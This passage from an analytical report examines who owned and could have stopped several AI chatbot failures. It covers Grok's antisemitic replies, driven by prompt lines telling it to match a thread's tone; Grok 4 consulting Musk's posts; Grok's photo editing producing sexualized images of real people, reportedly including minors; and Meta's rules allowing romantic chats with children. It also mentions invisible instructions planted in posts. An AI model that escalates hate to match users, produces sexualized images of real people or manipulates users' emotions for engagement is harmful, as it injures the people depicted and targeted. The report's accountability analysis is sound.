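xAI turned off Grok's text replies at 3:13 p.m., a little over 16 hours after the update. The company wrote that it had noticed the bad responses on the morning of July 8 and immediately begun investigating. If so, it let the bot go on posting for at least three hours after it knew.

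### How old instructions could produce such replies

To find the cause, xAI's engineers ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions one at a time and checking whether the behavior went away. They identified three passages. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another read, "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The last told it to reply like a human, keep things engaging and not repeat information from the original post.

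None of these is an instruction to hate anyone. To see how they could work together, suppose a football fan posts a rant calling a referee a cheat, and another fan tags Grok to ask what it thinks of him.

1. The software gives the model the instructions, the rant and the question. Under its usual instructions, Grok would look up the referee's record and report that he awards about as many penalties as anyone else.
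2. The old instructions tell it to reflect the tone of the post. The tone is furious, so a calm answer about penalties no longer fits.
3. The reply must also be engaging. A refusal would be dull, and so would a correction.
4. Grok can't simply agree, because it mustn't repeat what the post already contains. It has to add something, such as a new insult. (xAI didn't mention this effect, but it seems to follow from the wording.)
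5. Any reluctance it has from training might now count as political correctness, which it has orders not to fear.
6. Its insult becomes part of the thread. When the next fan asks a follow-up question, the model reads its own insult as context and matches that.

The result is a rude bot when a football fan asks about a referee. If an antisemite asks about a Jewish surname instead, the same steps lead to something like the Steinberg thread, where each question was a little worse than the last and Grok's answers worsened to match.

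xAI's explanation covers most of these steps. It admitted that the lines had steered Grok into ignoring its "core values" to make responses engaging, and had reinforced whatever leanings users had already brought out, including hate speech in the same thread. 80,000 Hours suggests a further loop. Grok can search X, so by midday it might have been finding posts about its own behavior and taking them as a guide to who it was. Outsiders don't know enough about the system to confirm this.

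Not every reply fits the explanation that the old instructions were responsible. Engadget reported that some contained unprompted Nazi references. This is hard to check from screenshots because, as Mowshowitz noted, users can put invisible instructions in their posts. He also reproduces a reply in which Grok agreed that Jewish executives dominate Hollywood and that critics thought they promoted subversive themes. He places it after the July 4 upgrade but before the worst posts. If it came before 11 p.m. on July 7, the old instructions can't have caused it, and the instructions or training that xAI had deliberately chosen were already producing milder antisemitic replies.

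### The May promises in July

xAI had made its promises less than eight weeks earlier. The repository did exist. On xAI's GitHub page, it appears as a collection of prompts for both the chat assistant and the @grok bot on X. But the software developer Willison (2025) searched its history for the line about offending politically correct people and found that it had never been there. He also noted that staff updated the repository by hand, so nothing guaranteed that the published text matched what the bot was using.

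The line may be missing for an innocent reason. xAI only began publishing prompts in May, so instructions it had retired before then would never have appeared. But users need to know which instructions a bot is running on now, and for 16 hours the public text was wrong. It misled even careful readers such as Willison, whose best guess on July 10 was that the published lines about media bias and political incorrectness had caused the antisemitic posts. Two days later he had to add that xAI was blaming lines nobody outside the company had seen.

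Gruber (2025), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, concluded that xAI didn't publish all its prompts, even though publishing them had been the company's main argument for why people should trust it after May. He was right about @grok, but his post also relied on a report that the prompt for Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, was hidden. Willison later thought this might be only a display fault.

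It is not known whether the extra checks on prompt edits were in place. Even working checks might have missed this change, because an engineer had altered the software that decides which instructions to include, rather than editing the prompt directly. A rule that protects the prompt file wouldn't apply, and a reviewer might have seen a few lines of code with no mention of Grok's manner. To catch the problem, someone had to compare the full text sent to the model with the text the company had approved, or test the updated bot on a few hostile threads before leaving it to run overnight.

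The monitoring team should have guarded against this kind of accident. 80,000 Hours notes that the team was supposed to be in place by then and that nobody noticed the change until morning. It isn't clear whether xAI had hired the team, whether anyone was on duty that night, or whether the people on duty could turn the bot off. If they couldn't, that would be an ownership gap. This possibility is worth taking seriously because hours passed between xAI noticing the problem and stopping the replies, though staff may have spent those hours hoping for a quick fix.

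xAI's first statement, on the evening of July 8, hints at another missing safeguard. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes the company as having taken action "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". So either no filter had been checking replies before they went out, or the one xAI had was no good.

After the incident, xAI removed the old code, reorganized the system around it and published the new prompt. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* reports that the revised instructions told Grok to trust its own knowledge and values and to assume bias both in the media and on X. The earlier instructions had covered bias in the media but not on X.

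### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, the day after it had silenced the bot. Within a day, users found that when they asked its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts first. One of its searches combined Musk's account name with Israel, Palestine, Hamas and Gaza.

Nobody seems to have told Grok 4 to search for xAI's or Musk's views. According to xAI's explanation, which Willison reproduces, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions, but that xAI had made it, so it looked for what the company or Musk might have said. When asked for its surname, it searched the web, found jokes about the previous week's events, and answered "MechaHitler".

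By July 15, xAI had fixed both problems by editing the prompt. It added instructions to base answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok, and not to trust outside sources about Grok's own identity. The company also appears to have removed the permission to be politically incorrect, according to BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses*. This time the edits appeared on GitHub, as xAI had promised in May, and Willison could link to them. Still, a few questions on current politics before launch would probably have exposed the searches. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document describing a model and its testing.

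### Rival explanations for July

xAI blamed its code, and was explicit that the fault lay in the instructions and not in the model. Musk's explanation, on July 9, was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which let people manipulate it. These are compatible, since the old instructions told the bot to go along with the thread. But they put the weight in different places. A faulty code path is an accident that anyone might have, while a model that will praise Hitler because a user wants it to has a weakness that was there before the accident.

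Several outsiders thought the weakness mattered more. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who found it credulous to blame a prompt, because other companies' models don't become Nazis when someone changes a few lines. Mowshowitz was very confident that adding the line about political incorrectness to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have had that effect, and he presumed that xAI had also changed Grok's training. Both wrote before xAI published the three operative passages, so they were judging a different, milder prompt. Their point about other models may still hold, but nobody seems to have tested it with the full set of old instructions.

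xAI itself also mentioned training first, in a July 8 statement about "training only truth-seeking" and updating the model where training could be improved. Musk had long blamed training for chatbots' politics, and had said in 2023 that he wanted to build an AI because others were learning to be politically correct. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, thought xAI had probably put Grok 4 into the bot early and would have to retrain it, according to Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, a researcher named Messing considered whether the training text had become more hateful as X relaxed its moderation. It may have, but such a gradual change would not easily explain why Grok went wrong overnight.

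The best arguments for xAI's version are the suddenness of the change and Mowshowitz's observation that, by all reports, the private Grok was behaving normally while the public one praised Hitler. A badly trained model would probably have misbehaved in both places, unless the public and private versions used different models, as Ringer's theory would allow.

A former employee has since given another account. Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in April 2024, sued the company and its new owner, SpaceX, in June 2026 over his dismissal in September 2025. *Complaint* (2026), by his lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, alleges that the episode came from "clumsy and inappropriate instructions" meant to overcome a possible bias in the Grok 4 models. According to the complaint, Musk wanted models that rejected anything he considered woke, and xAI tried to achieve this through instructions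 when it should have fixed the bias in training.

Kim says that from about June 2025 he and Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, studied Grok's political bias and its treatment of different racial groups. He says he warned Jimmy Ba, the cofounder he reported to, that the model was biased. In July, according to the complaint, Ba resisted adding guardrails to Grok 4 against the advice of Kim and others. Ba allegedly told people who raised such concerns that "AI safety is useless".

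The complaint attributes the campaign against wokeness to Musk, but it also claims that he expected proper safety testing and that Ba failed to carry out his directives. In September, Musk allegedly told Kim that he had asked Ba to name a single rubric xAI used to evaluate its models, and that Ba couldn't.

No court has tested these allegations. Kim wants damages, including for shares he says he lost, and a retaliation claim depends on his having raised serious warnings, so his lawyers had good reason to emphasize them. He would have heard Ba's remarks himself. He is a weaker witness to the cause of the July posts, because he ran research tools and the complaint doesn't claim that he saw the instructions being added. It also doesn't say who wrote the instructions or when, and it ties them to Grok 4, which xAI released the day after the posts.

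xAI's public account contradicts Kim's on whether anyone intended the instructions to be live. The two agree on more than they seem to, though. A line about not being afraid to offend politically correct people sounds very much like an attempt to cure a chatbot of wokeness. Somebody at xAI must have written it for that purpose or a similar one, the company dropped it, and an accident brought it back. On this reading, xAI is right about how the instructions returned and Kim is right about why they existed. That is probably close to the truth, but it rests on fitting together two accounts from parties with a lot to lose.

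### Who was responsible in July

The engineer who changed the upstream code could alter Grok's behavior, perhaps without knowing it. Whoever maintained the prompts could also alter it, and Musk could do so less directly. He publicly complained about individual answers, promised changes and announced them when they came. If anyone at xAI was responsible for Grok's politics, he was. But he was also asking for a bolder Grok, so it would be odd to count him as the safeguard against it going too far.

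It is much harder to find anyone who had the duty to check the bot's tone before an update. Code reviewers may have examined the change as code. The monitoring team, if it existed, was meant to respond after an update. The closest thing to a check on bias was Kim's study with Hendrycks. Kim said he felt he needed a research manager's support for it because the subject was so sensitive at xAI. Nothing in the complaint suggests that the study's findings could have held up a release.

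xAI appears to have had a wider ownership gap than OpenAI. OpenAI's Model Behavior team was responsible for judging ChatGPT's manner and did so, but was overruled. No source identifies a team with that job at xAI. The evidence isn't conclusive, because xAI has disclosed little about its organization and many of the inside details come from one side of a lawsuit. An ownership gap also can't explain all three episodes equally well. In May, even a clear owner with full authority over prompt edits would have needed a system that nobody could bypass.

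xAI somehow had the authority to stop the bot, since it did so at 3:13 p.m., but it didn't say who made the decision. The repair fell to engineers, who found the operative lines within days. Kim alleges that he moved to the safety team full-time only after the posts, and that he spent the rest of the summer measuring the biases he had warned about in June.

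## xAI and X, 2025 to 2026: image editing and the loss of safety staff

xAI merged with X in March 2025, so the two were already one company when Grok praised Hitler that July. Their staffs, however, seem to have gone on working largely apart. In December, xAI built Grok's photo editing into X. X's safety staff had been warning about tools like it, but they had trouble finding out whom to talk to at xAI.

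Most of the inside evidence comes from *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a February 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. The reporters interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, some of them anonymous, and obtained internal documents. Many of the claims about teams rest on two people each. Musk, X and xAI didn't answer detailed requests for comment.

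### Photo editing comes to X

Grok was altering photos of real people well before December. One person who worked on its image generator said users had been asking it to undress people since the spring of 2025 and estimated that it complied about 90% of the time. In June, an X post about such requests got more than 27 million views.

The December change gave anyone with an X account the image-editing tool, a feature The Independent dates to December 29. A user could alter a stranger's photo with a short written request, and Grok would post the result on X. David Thiel, a former chief technology officer of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told the Post that merging the tools let sexual images spread at unprecedented speed and scale. Most large AI companies strictly limited edits of real people.

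X's usual filter for child sexual abuse material couldn't catch the new images because it relied on hash-matching, which only recognizes images already in a database of known illegal material. Hash-matching is good at catching recirculated images.

Suppose a user takes a pupil's portrait from a school website and asks Grok for an illegal edit. The portrait isn't in the database because it is an ordinary photo, and the edited version isn't there because Grok has just made it. If someone reports the new image and specialists add it, the filter will catch copies of it, but the next edit of the same portrait won't be in the database.

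To stop such images, a company needs either software that classifies what a picture shows or a model that refuses the request. Refusal is better because the image never exists. But xAI controlled the model, while X's moderators had to handle whatever it posted.

### How many images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. CCDH is a British nonprofit and a longtime critic of Musk, as Dodds notes in *Inside Grok’s pivot to porn*. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok produced in that period and scaled up the results, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. A table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* shows that CCDH classed 12,995 of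 the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualized.

With a sample that large, the margin of error from chance on the 65% is less than one percentage point. The figure for children is less certain because it is based on only about 100 images, or one in 200 of the sample. Chance alone could put the true number anywhere between roughly 18,000 and 28,000.

CCDH's definition of "sexualized" matters more to the total than chance does. It counted realistic pictures of people in swimwear or underwear, so the total includes some that would look like ordinary holiday photos. We also can't tell from the total how many of the people were real or had consented. The table describes the analysis as AI-assisted, while a CCDH spokesperson quoted in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* said the sample was manually reviewed. Both could be true if people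 checked the images the software had selected.

The New York Times (2026) made its own, more cautious estimate that at least 1.8 million posts, or 41%, contained sexualized images of women. CCDH's figure for women alone was almost 2 million, according to The Independent. The two figures are fairly close, although they cover slightly different periods. The headline totals probably differ mostly because the Times counted only women.

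Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images" from Grok. This doesn't directly contradict CCDH's estimate, since an image could meet CCDH's definition without nudity. He also said people might sometimes get unexpected results by hacking Grok's prompts. That might explain a few illegal images, but not why at least 41% of the tool's output was sexualized.

### Warnings from X's staff

Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that users could use the AI tools to make sexual images of children or celebrities that might break the law. The teams also struggled to work out which xAI team to contact. X had no chief executive of its own to take up the matter, because Linda Yaccarino had left in July 2025 and the company hadn't replaced her by the following February, according to *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026).

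xAI's AI safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams. This is a strikingly small number, but the team's assignment may have mattered more than its size. Its job was to prevent major harms, such as people using Grok to build cyberweapons. Thirty people with the same job might not have tested photo editing either.

A small group of senior leaders at xAI oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behavior. So by late 2025 xAI had people responsible for Grok's behavior, though it's unclear whether anyone had that job during the July episode. Three of these leaders announced in early December that they were leaving, weeks before the editing feature reached X. The Post gives no reasons for their departures and doesn't say whether any of them had reviewed the feature. Even if they left for unrelated reasons, X's staff now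 had fewer people at xAI to turn to.

### A gap between two companies

The ownership gap opened when xAI's tool began publishing on X's site. The people who had to keep illegal images off the site couldn't hold back the tool, and the people who built it weren't responsible for removing illegal images from the site. Listing each company's teams wouldn't have revealed this gap, because X had people responsible for illegal images on its site and xAI had people responsible for the safety of its products.

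The merger left this gap open and may have made it easier to overlook. Independent companies that connect their products usually negotiate a contract, and lawyers on each side ask who is liable if something goes wrong. Two parts of the same company can skip that negotiation, especially when one man runs both and wants the feature soon.

X's filings to the European Union have a similar gap. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X had produced three annual reports without mentioning Grok as a potential risk. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X or a related system, though X might answer that Grok is a separate service.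 No regulator has yet ruled on this argument.

### Limits on editing

On January 9, X restricted the feature to paying users. Critics said this merely made money from the abuse. Further technical limits on edits that undress people followed on January 14. X said it would block images of real people in revealing clothing where such images were illegal, and that xAI would do the same in the separate Grok app. The Post found that users in the United States could still make such images in the app after that announcement.

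These limits applied only to new images. CCDH found that 29% of the sexualized images of children in its sample were still on X on January 15. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit AI-generated images were still on Grok's own platform.

The limits on new images also seem not to have fully worked. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in October that Grok kept producing sexualized images even when users said the people shown hadn't consented. The article doesn't date the tests, so X and xAI may have tightened the limits since.

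### The reorganization under SpaceX

Musk merged xAI into SpaceX in early February 2026. On February 10, Jimmy Ba, the cofounder who led research and safety, announced that he was leaving. (Devin Kim alleges in a lawsuit that Ba called AI safety useless.) Half of xAI's 12 founders had now gone, including Igor Babuschkin, who had publicly explained the first prompt episode and left in August 2025.

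Musk said some of the departures were part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Former employees gave The Verge a different explanation, which Tangermann summarizes in *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company’s Carelessness*. One called safety a "dead org" at xAI. Another said there was "zero safety whatsoever" in the image model or the chatbot, and that Musk was trying to make the model more unhinged because he saw safety as a form of censorship.

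"Zero" is probably an exaggeration. Both speakers were anonymous and had recently left the company, and the Post had counted two or three people on the AI safety team for most of the previous year. But neither account suggests that a safety team at xAI could stop a product.

Musk replied to such criticism that safety is everyone's job. This has some merit, because engineers who leave safety to a small separate team may stop thinking about it themselves. But a duty that everyone shares is easy to neglect. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* describes product managers who assumed that other teams were handling responsible AI. Shared responsibility also works only if any employee can object and be heard, and one of the former employees told The Verge, "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants."

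xAI itself didn't rely entirely on Musk's principle. After the scandal it tried to recruit more people to the AI safety team and advertised new safety jobs. One was for a manager to deal with law enforcement, and another was for someone to build models that detect abuse, spam and threats to child safety. The second job comes much closer to the December failure than the old team's work on cyberweapons did. But an advertisement doesn't establish that xAI filled the job or gave the new person any power over releases.

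It is unclear who holds these duties in late 2026. Nolan's report on Ba's departure named no successor, and the company has changed again since. When Oregon's attorney general sued the company in November, the suit named it as SpaceX Super Intelligence, according to Focal News' *Oregon AG Sues Musk's X and xAI Over Grok's Explicit Deepfakes* (2026).

### The regulators' cases

Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened an investigation into X on January 12, 2026. In February it decided that it couldn't investigate xAI over illegal images made in the standalone Grok app, as Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications determined xAI out of jurisdiction for investigation into X* records. Ofcom explained that pictures a chatbot creates without searching the internet are generally outside Britain's Online Safety Act, unless they are pornographic or people can share them with the chatbot's other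 users. The Act might therefore cover a picture that Grok posts on X but not the same picture made by the same model in the standalone app.

Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists the later steps. In February, Ofcom announced an audit in which its researchers would test X and Grok from their own accounts. On October 14, it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and complaints. It set aside X's duties to protect children from harmful material, without making findings on them, after X fixed a fault that had let unverified accounts see pornography. The fault wasn't directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still lists the case as open, and Ofcom has promised another update before the end of the year. If X broke the law, Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

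The European Commission opened its own case on January 26. The case concerns whether X properly assessed the risks of adding Grok's functions to the site, and whether X sent the Commission a special report on those risks before launch (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). No former employee has said whether anyone at X formally reviewed the editing feature, but the investigation could reveal this. The Commission can fine X up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, according to Euronews (2026), but Vergnolle described the case as still undecided on December 3, 2026.

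California's attorney general also began an investigation in January and doesn't appear to have announced a result. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on November 23. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reports that the states blame the choices made in building Grok. Focal News' *Virginia and Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok's Sexualized Imagery* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of deliberately removing safeguards from the image generator. The company says it condemns such content and will pursue the people responsible. No court has tested the claims. Oregon's suit names both X and the AI company, so the boundary between them may matter less there than it did in Britain.

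### Who could have stopped it

xAI's engineers could change what Grok was willing to edit, X could restrict the feature on its site, and Musk could order either. X's safety staff had the clearest duty to look for illegal images, and they did warn about them. They evidently couldn't stop the launch. Whether xAI's product safety leaders could have done so is unknown, and some of them may already have been on their way out. The repair took both companies, with X limiting the site and xAI limiting the app.

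This fits the definition of an ownership gap, but the gap probably isn't the main reason the images spread. X's warnings had reached management, and Musk had authority over both groups of staff. After he left his government post in May 2025, he repeatedly promoted a new measure in meetings, according to two people. The measure, called "user active seconds", tracked how long people spent talking with Grok. xAI had once told staff labeling Grok's output to skip sexual material so that the model wouldn't learn to produce it, but had dropped the rule by that summer.

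The Post also found instructions in the website's source code for Grok's companion characters to use emotion to hold people's attention, and for one character to be sexual. This is stronger evidence than employees' memories, because the reporters could verify the text. It shows that xAI deliberately used sexual content to keep people talking, but not that Musk wanted illegal images or had read the warnings from X.

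The slow response is harder to excuse. In July 2025, xAI turned off Grok's text replies on the day it noticed the antisemitic posts. This time it left the editing feature open to everyone for 11 days, and to paying users for another five, before adding technical limits. Confusion about which xAI team to call might explain why a warning got lost before the launch, but not why the company waited so long once governments were complaining. Meanwhile, Musk was boasting about Grok's place in the app rankings. Grok's average daily downloads from January 1 to 19 were 72% higher than in the same part of December.

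## What the incidents have in common and where they differ

The table shows who could change, check, stop and repair the behavior in each of the six incidents. "Unknown" means that the answer is not in any public source.

| | Gemini's pictures, Feb 2024 | GPT-4o's flattery, Apr 2025 | Grok's ignored sources, Feb 2025 | Grok on South Africa, May 2025 | Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Grok's photo editing, Dec 2025 |
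|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer that changed | Probably a step that rewrote requests; unknown for the refusals | Reward signals in post-training | System prompt | System prompt | Software that assembles the prompt | New feature on X |
| Who could change it | App team and Google DeepMind; owner of the rewriting step unknown | Engineers who set the reward signals | At least one fairly new employee | Someone able to bypass review; name unknown | xAI engineers | xAI (model), X (site), Musk (both) |
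| Who had to check it | Responsible Innovation for fairness; unknown for historical accuracy | Model Behavior team | Code reviewers, reportedly | Code reviewers | Unknown | X's safety staff for illegal images; unknown at xAI |
| Who could stop it | Unknown | Unnamed decision-makers; probably not Model Behavior | Code reviewers, presumably | Code reviewers, on paper | Unknown | Musk; evidently not X's safety staff |
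| Who repaired it | App team | Several ChatGPT teams | xAI engineers | xAI staff | xAI engineers | X and xAI |
| Who noticed first | Users, or possibly staff before launch | Model Behavior testers, before launch | Users | Users | Users | X's safety staff, before launch |
| Time to repair | Off 1 day after the outcry; back after 6 months | 5 days to a full rollback | Unknown | Several hours | 16 hours to switch off | 16 days to technical limits, which were leaky |
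| Main evidence about teams | Anonymous staff, organization chart | Company reports, staff interviews | A cofounder's posts | Company statement | Company statement, untested lawsuit | Former staff, internal documents |

The row on who could stop the release is the least well supported. Google, OpenAI and xAI all explained roughly what went wrong, but none has named the person who could have held the release back. The row lists code reviewers based on xAI's own brief statements, and one of the two edits bypassed those reviewers.

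How long a fix took depended mostly on which layer had changed, and prompt edits were the quickest to undo. The photo-editing tool was the exception. It took longer to fix than expected, since switching off a feature should be quick, as it was when Google switched off Gemini's image feature.

### Missing owners and missing tests

Unclear ownership would explain the most about Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025. Nobody at xAI is known to have had the job of checking the bot's tone, though someone may have had it.

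The best-documented gap is the one between X and xAI in December, but it probably wasn't decisive, because warnings from X's staff still reached management.

The May edit is evidence against the ownership explanation, because xAI says the change had owners and someone bypassed them. The February edit may also be evidence against it, if reviewers saw the line and let it through.

The lack of a test best explains the failure of Gemini's historical pictures, since a short list of obvious requests would have exposed the fault. It is the weakest explanation for the photo-editing tool, because X's safety staff were already telling people about the harm and a test would only have confirmed it.

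This explanation fits almost any failure, since a test that caught the fault would have prevented the incident if people had acted on the result. It is more useful to ask why the test was missing. At OpenAI, it wasn't missing because nobody had thought of the risk. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's staff were arguing about emotional manipulation by chatbots in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. The argument concerned Replika, an app for creating AI friends that ran on OpenAI's model. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at the company, told the reporters that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." When she tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

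Dependence on a chatbot is a different problem from flattery, and OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. But OpenAI had already had this argument, so it had good reason to check what happens when it rewards a model for pleasing people.

### Overruled warnings and wishes from above

OpenAI is the clearest case of an overruled warning, because the company admits that it weighed its testers' doubts against users' reactions and gave the users' reactions more weight. The photo-editing tool also fits this explanation, though nobody has shown that an executive read the warnings and rejected them. The three incidents involving Grok's instructions count against it, because nobody is on record as having objected to any of those changes before it went live. Devin Kim alleges that he warned about Grok's bias, but the warning he describes was about the model in general, not a particular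 update.

There is stronger evidence that companies overruled people to increase usage than that they did so to release sooner. OpenAI's A/B test favored the flattering model, and xAI measured how many seconds people spent with Grok. The evidence of haste is more general, and no source identifies a test that would have caught one of these faults if a manager had not cut it short to meet a deadline.

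The remaining possibility is that the person in charge wanted something close to the result. This fits Grok's July posts better than the other prompt incidents, since Musk had long objected to politically correct chatbots. It fits GPT-4o worst, since Altman publicly complained about the flattery within days.

That explanation depends heavily on what counts as "close to", however. Google wanted variety in its pictures and OpenAI wanted answers that people liked, so nearly every fault in the table is an exaggerated version of something a manager had asked for. A stricter test is whether the person in charge would have approved the actual output if shown it the day before launch. Google would surely have rejected the Nazi uniforms and approved the varied auto mechanics. xAI would very probably have rejected the praise for Hitler, given how fast it apologized. The photo-editing tool is harder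 to judge, because 16 days is a long time for a company to tolerate something it would have refused to launch, though reluctance to admit a mistake could also explain the delay.

These explanations can also reinforce each other. If bias was as sensitive a subject at xAI as Kim says, staff were unlikely to write tests for behavior the boss seemed to like, or to volunteer to take responsibility for it.

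### Telling a gap from a decision

From outside, a bad release looks much the same whether no one clearly owned the decision or someone with clear authority made it. In both cases, the company apologizes and promises better tests, and the difference is in its internal records.

If the invented tutoring chatbot sneered at pupils because of a gap in responsibility, an investigator would expect to find a launch form with no line for tone, a tester's note addressed to nobody in particular, and perhaps a message asking whose problem this was. If it happened because the head of product overruled a hold on the launch, the investigator should find a warning sent to that person beforehand and some kind of answer.

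The most useful document would be a policy from before the incident that names who may hold back a release. The next most useful would be the record of the approval and whatever the approver had read. It would also help to know whether anyone had ever held back a release, because a power that nobody has dared to use may have no effect in practice.

Cases where no one responded to a warning are harder to classify. An executive who read a clear warning and did nothing made a decision, even if they put nothing in writing. If the warning never got further than a Slack channel, a gap is more likely. For OpenAI's April update, it is still not known how far any warning got.

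Public apologies are poor evidence of who was responsible, because the person who explains a fault may simply be good at explaining. Joanne Jang, then head of the Model Behavior team, told Reddit users that OpenAI "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used their feedback, according to Georgetown Law. Her team had objected to the resulting model, and no source says that the team had set the reward signals.

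### Meta's chatbot rules

By contrast, some of Meta's internal records did become public. In August 2025, Reuters described a Meta rulebook of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", that set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots.

Meta's rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to the Reuters report carried by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. But they forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the rulebook, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules.

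Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It removed the passages about romance with children after Reuters asked about them, and its spokesman Andy Stone called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". Stone said that Meta's policies prohibited sexualized role play between adults and minors, though he admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. The company declined to release the revised rules.

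More evidence emerged in January 2026 from a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general, who had obtained Meta employees' emails and messages. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes the filings. In January 2024, around the time the chatbots came out, Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that it was neither advisable nor defensible to offer adults romantic chatbots that posed as minors. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block them. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, asked in an email whether Meta really wanted to be known for sexual chatbots that teenagers used.

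The filings also contain evidence of what Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wanted. According to a summary of a February 2024 meeting, he thought the rules should be "less restrictive than proposed" and that adults should be able to have racier conversations. In March, an employee wrote that colleagues had "pushed hard" for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, but that the leaders of the AI group had refused, citing a "Mark decision". At the time, staff were working on romance chatbots that users under 18 would be allowed to use.

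But according to another message from February 2024, Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers, and to stop adults from using underage characters for romance. Stone cited this in Meta's defense and accused the attorney general of cherry-picking. Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents in the filing, so his views come from other people's notes and messages. The parts Reuters quotes don't show who drafted the passage about children or whether Zuckerberg ever saw the rulebook.

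Senator Ed Markey had also warned Meta in 2023 that chatbots without proper safeguards were a danger to minors, and he reminded the company of that warning in 2025. In January 2026, Meta removed teenagers' access to its AI companions until it could build a new version.

The New Mexico trial didn't settle who was responsible for the rules. It mainly concerned Facebook and Instagram themselves, and ended with Meta owing $942 million in penalties and remediation (New Mexico Department of Justice, *State of New Mexico v. Meta*, 2026). But Damon McCoy, a computer scientist and expert witness, testified that Meta had released chatbot features without proper testing (Hughes, *Meta 'shipped' products without proper testing, expert says in New Mexico trial*, 2026).

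New Mexico's First Judicial District Court briefly addressed Meta's chatbots in its *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). The judge noted that Meta had described at length how teenagers get around its safety tools, yet expressed "exasperated surprise" that people misused its chatbots. He found that such misuse was to be expected. His order requires Meta to keep users under 18 in New Mexico out of romantic or sexualized exchanges with its chatbots, and to stop adults there from using the chatbots to simulate such exchanges with minors.

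### What several approvals imply

On paper, Meta's rulebook had several owners, because several departments had approved it and presumably at least one of them could have refused. A better test wouldn't have helped much, because a tester who followed the rulebook would have had to mark a romantic reply to a child as acceptable. The fault at Meta was in the written rule itself, whereas OpenAI's written rule prohibited flattery and training produced it anyway.

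The approvals may have been shallow. A lawyer reads a document like this for liability and an engineer for whether contractors can apply it, and each may trust somebody else to judge whether it is good for children. A terrible passage in a 200-page document could survive that kind of review, and Meta's description of the passage as "erroneous" suggests something like this happened. If so, the approvals hid the fact that nobody had checked whether the document was good for children.

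The approvers may instead have understood the passage and accepted it because the company's leaders wanted looser rules. The filings somewhat support this reading. The people in charge of child safety had objected in writing to something closely related, and Meta went on building romance chatbots for minors. The rulebook also drew the line roughly where Zuckerberg reportedly did, between romance and explicit sex. The resemblance is limited, because one of the rulebook's examples involved an eight-year-old, while the messages about what Zuckerberg wanted for young users concerned teenagers.

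On either reading, counting approvals is a bad way to measure ownership. Sinha and Davis knew the most about harm to children, and nothing suggests they could hold the chatbots back. Meta therefore looks a lot like OpenAI, where Model Behavior recognized the flattery and probably couldn't stop it. The ownership explanation is more plausible if it concerns whether the people who understood the harm could stop the release, not whether somebody had signed off.

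Stretching the idea this way risks finding a gap in every failure, since a behavior with no owner would have one, and so would a behavior with four approvers if they were the wrong four. The only way to avoid this is to use documents that predate the failure to establish who had the duty and the authority. Meta's rulebook names the departments that approved it, but no public document describes their powers. For most cells in the table, there is even less documentation.

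### How the cases were chosen

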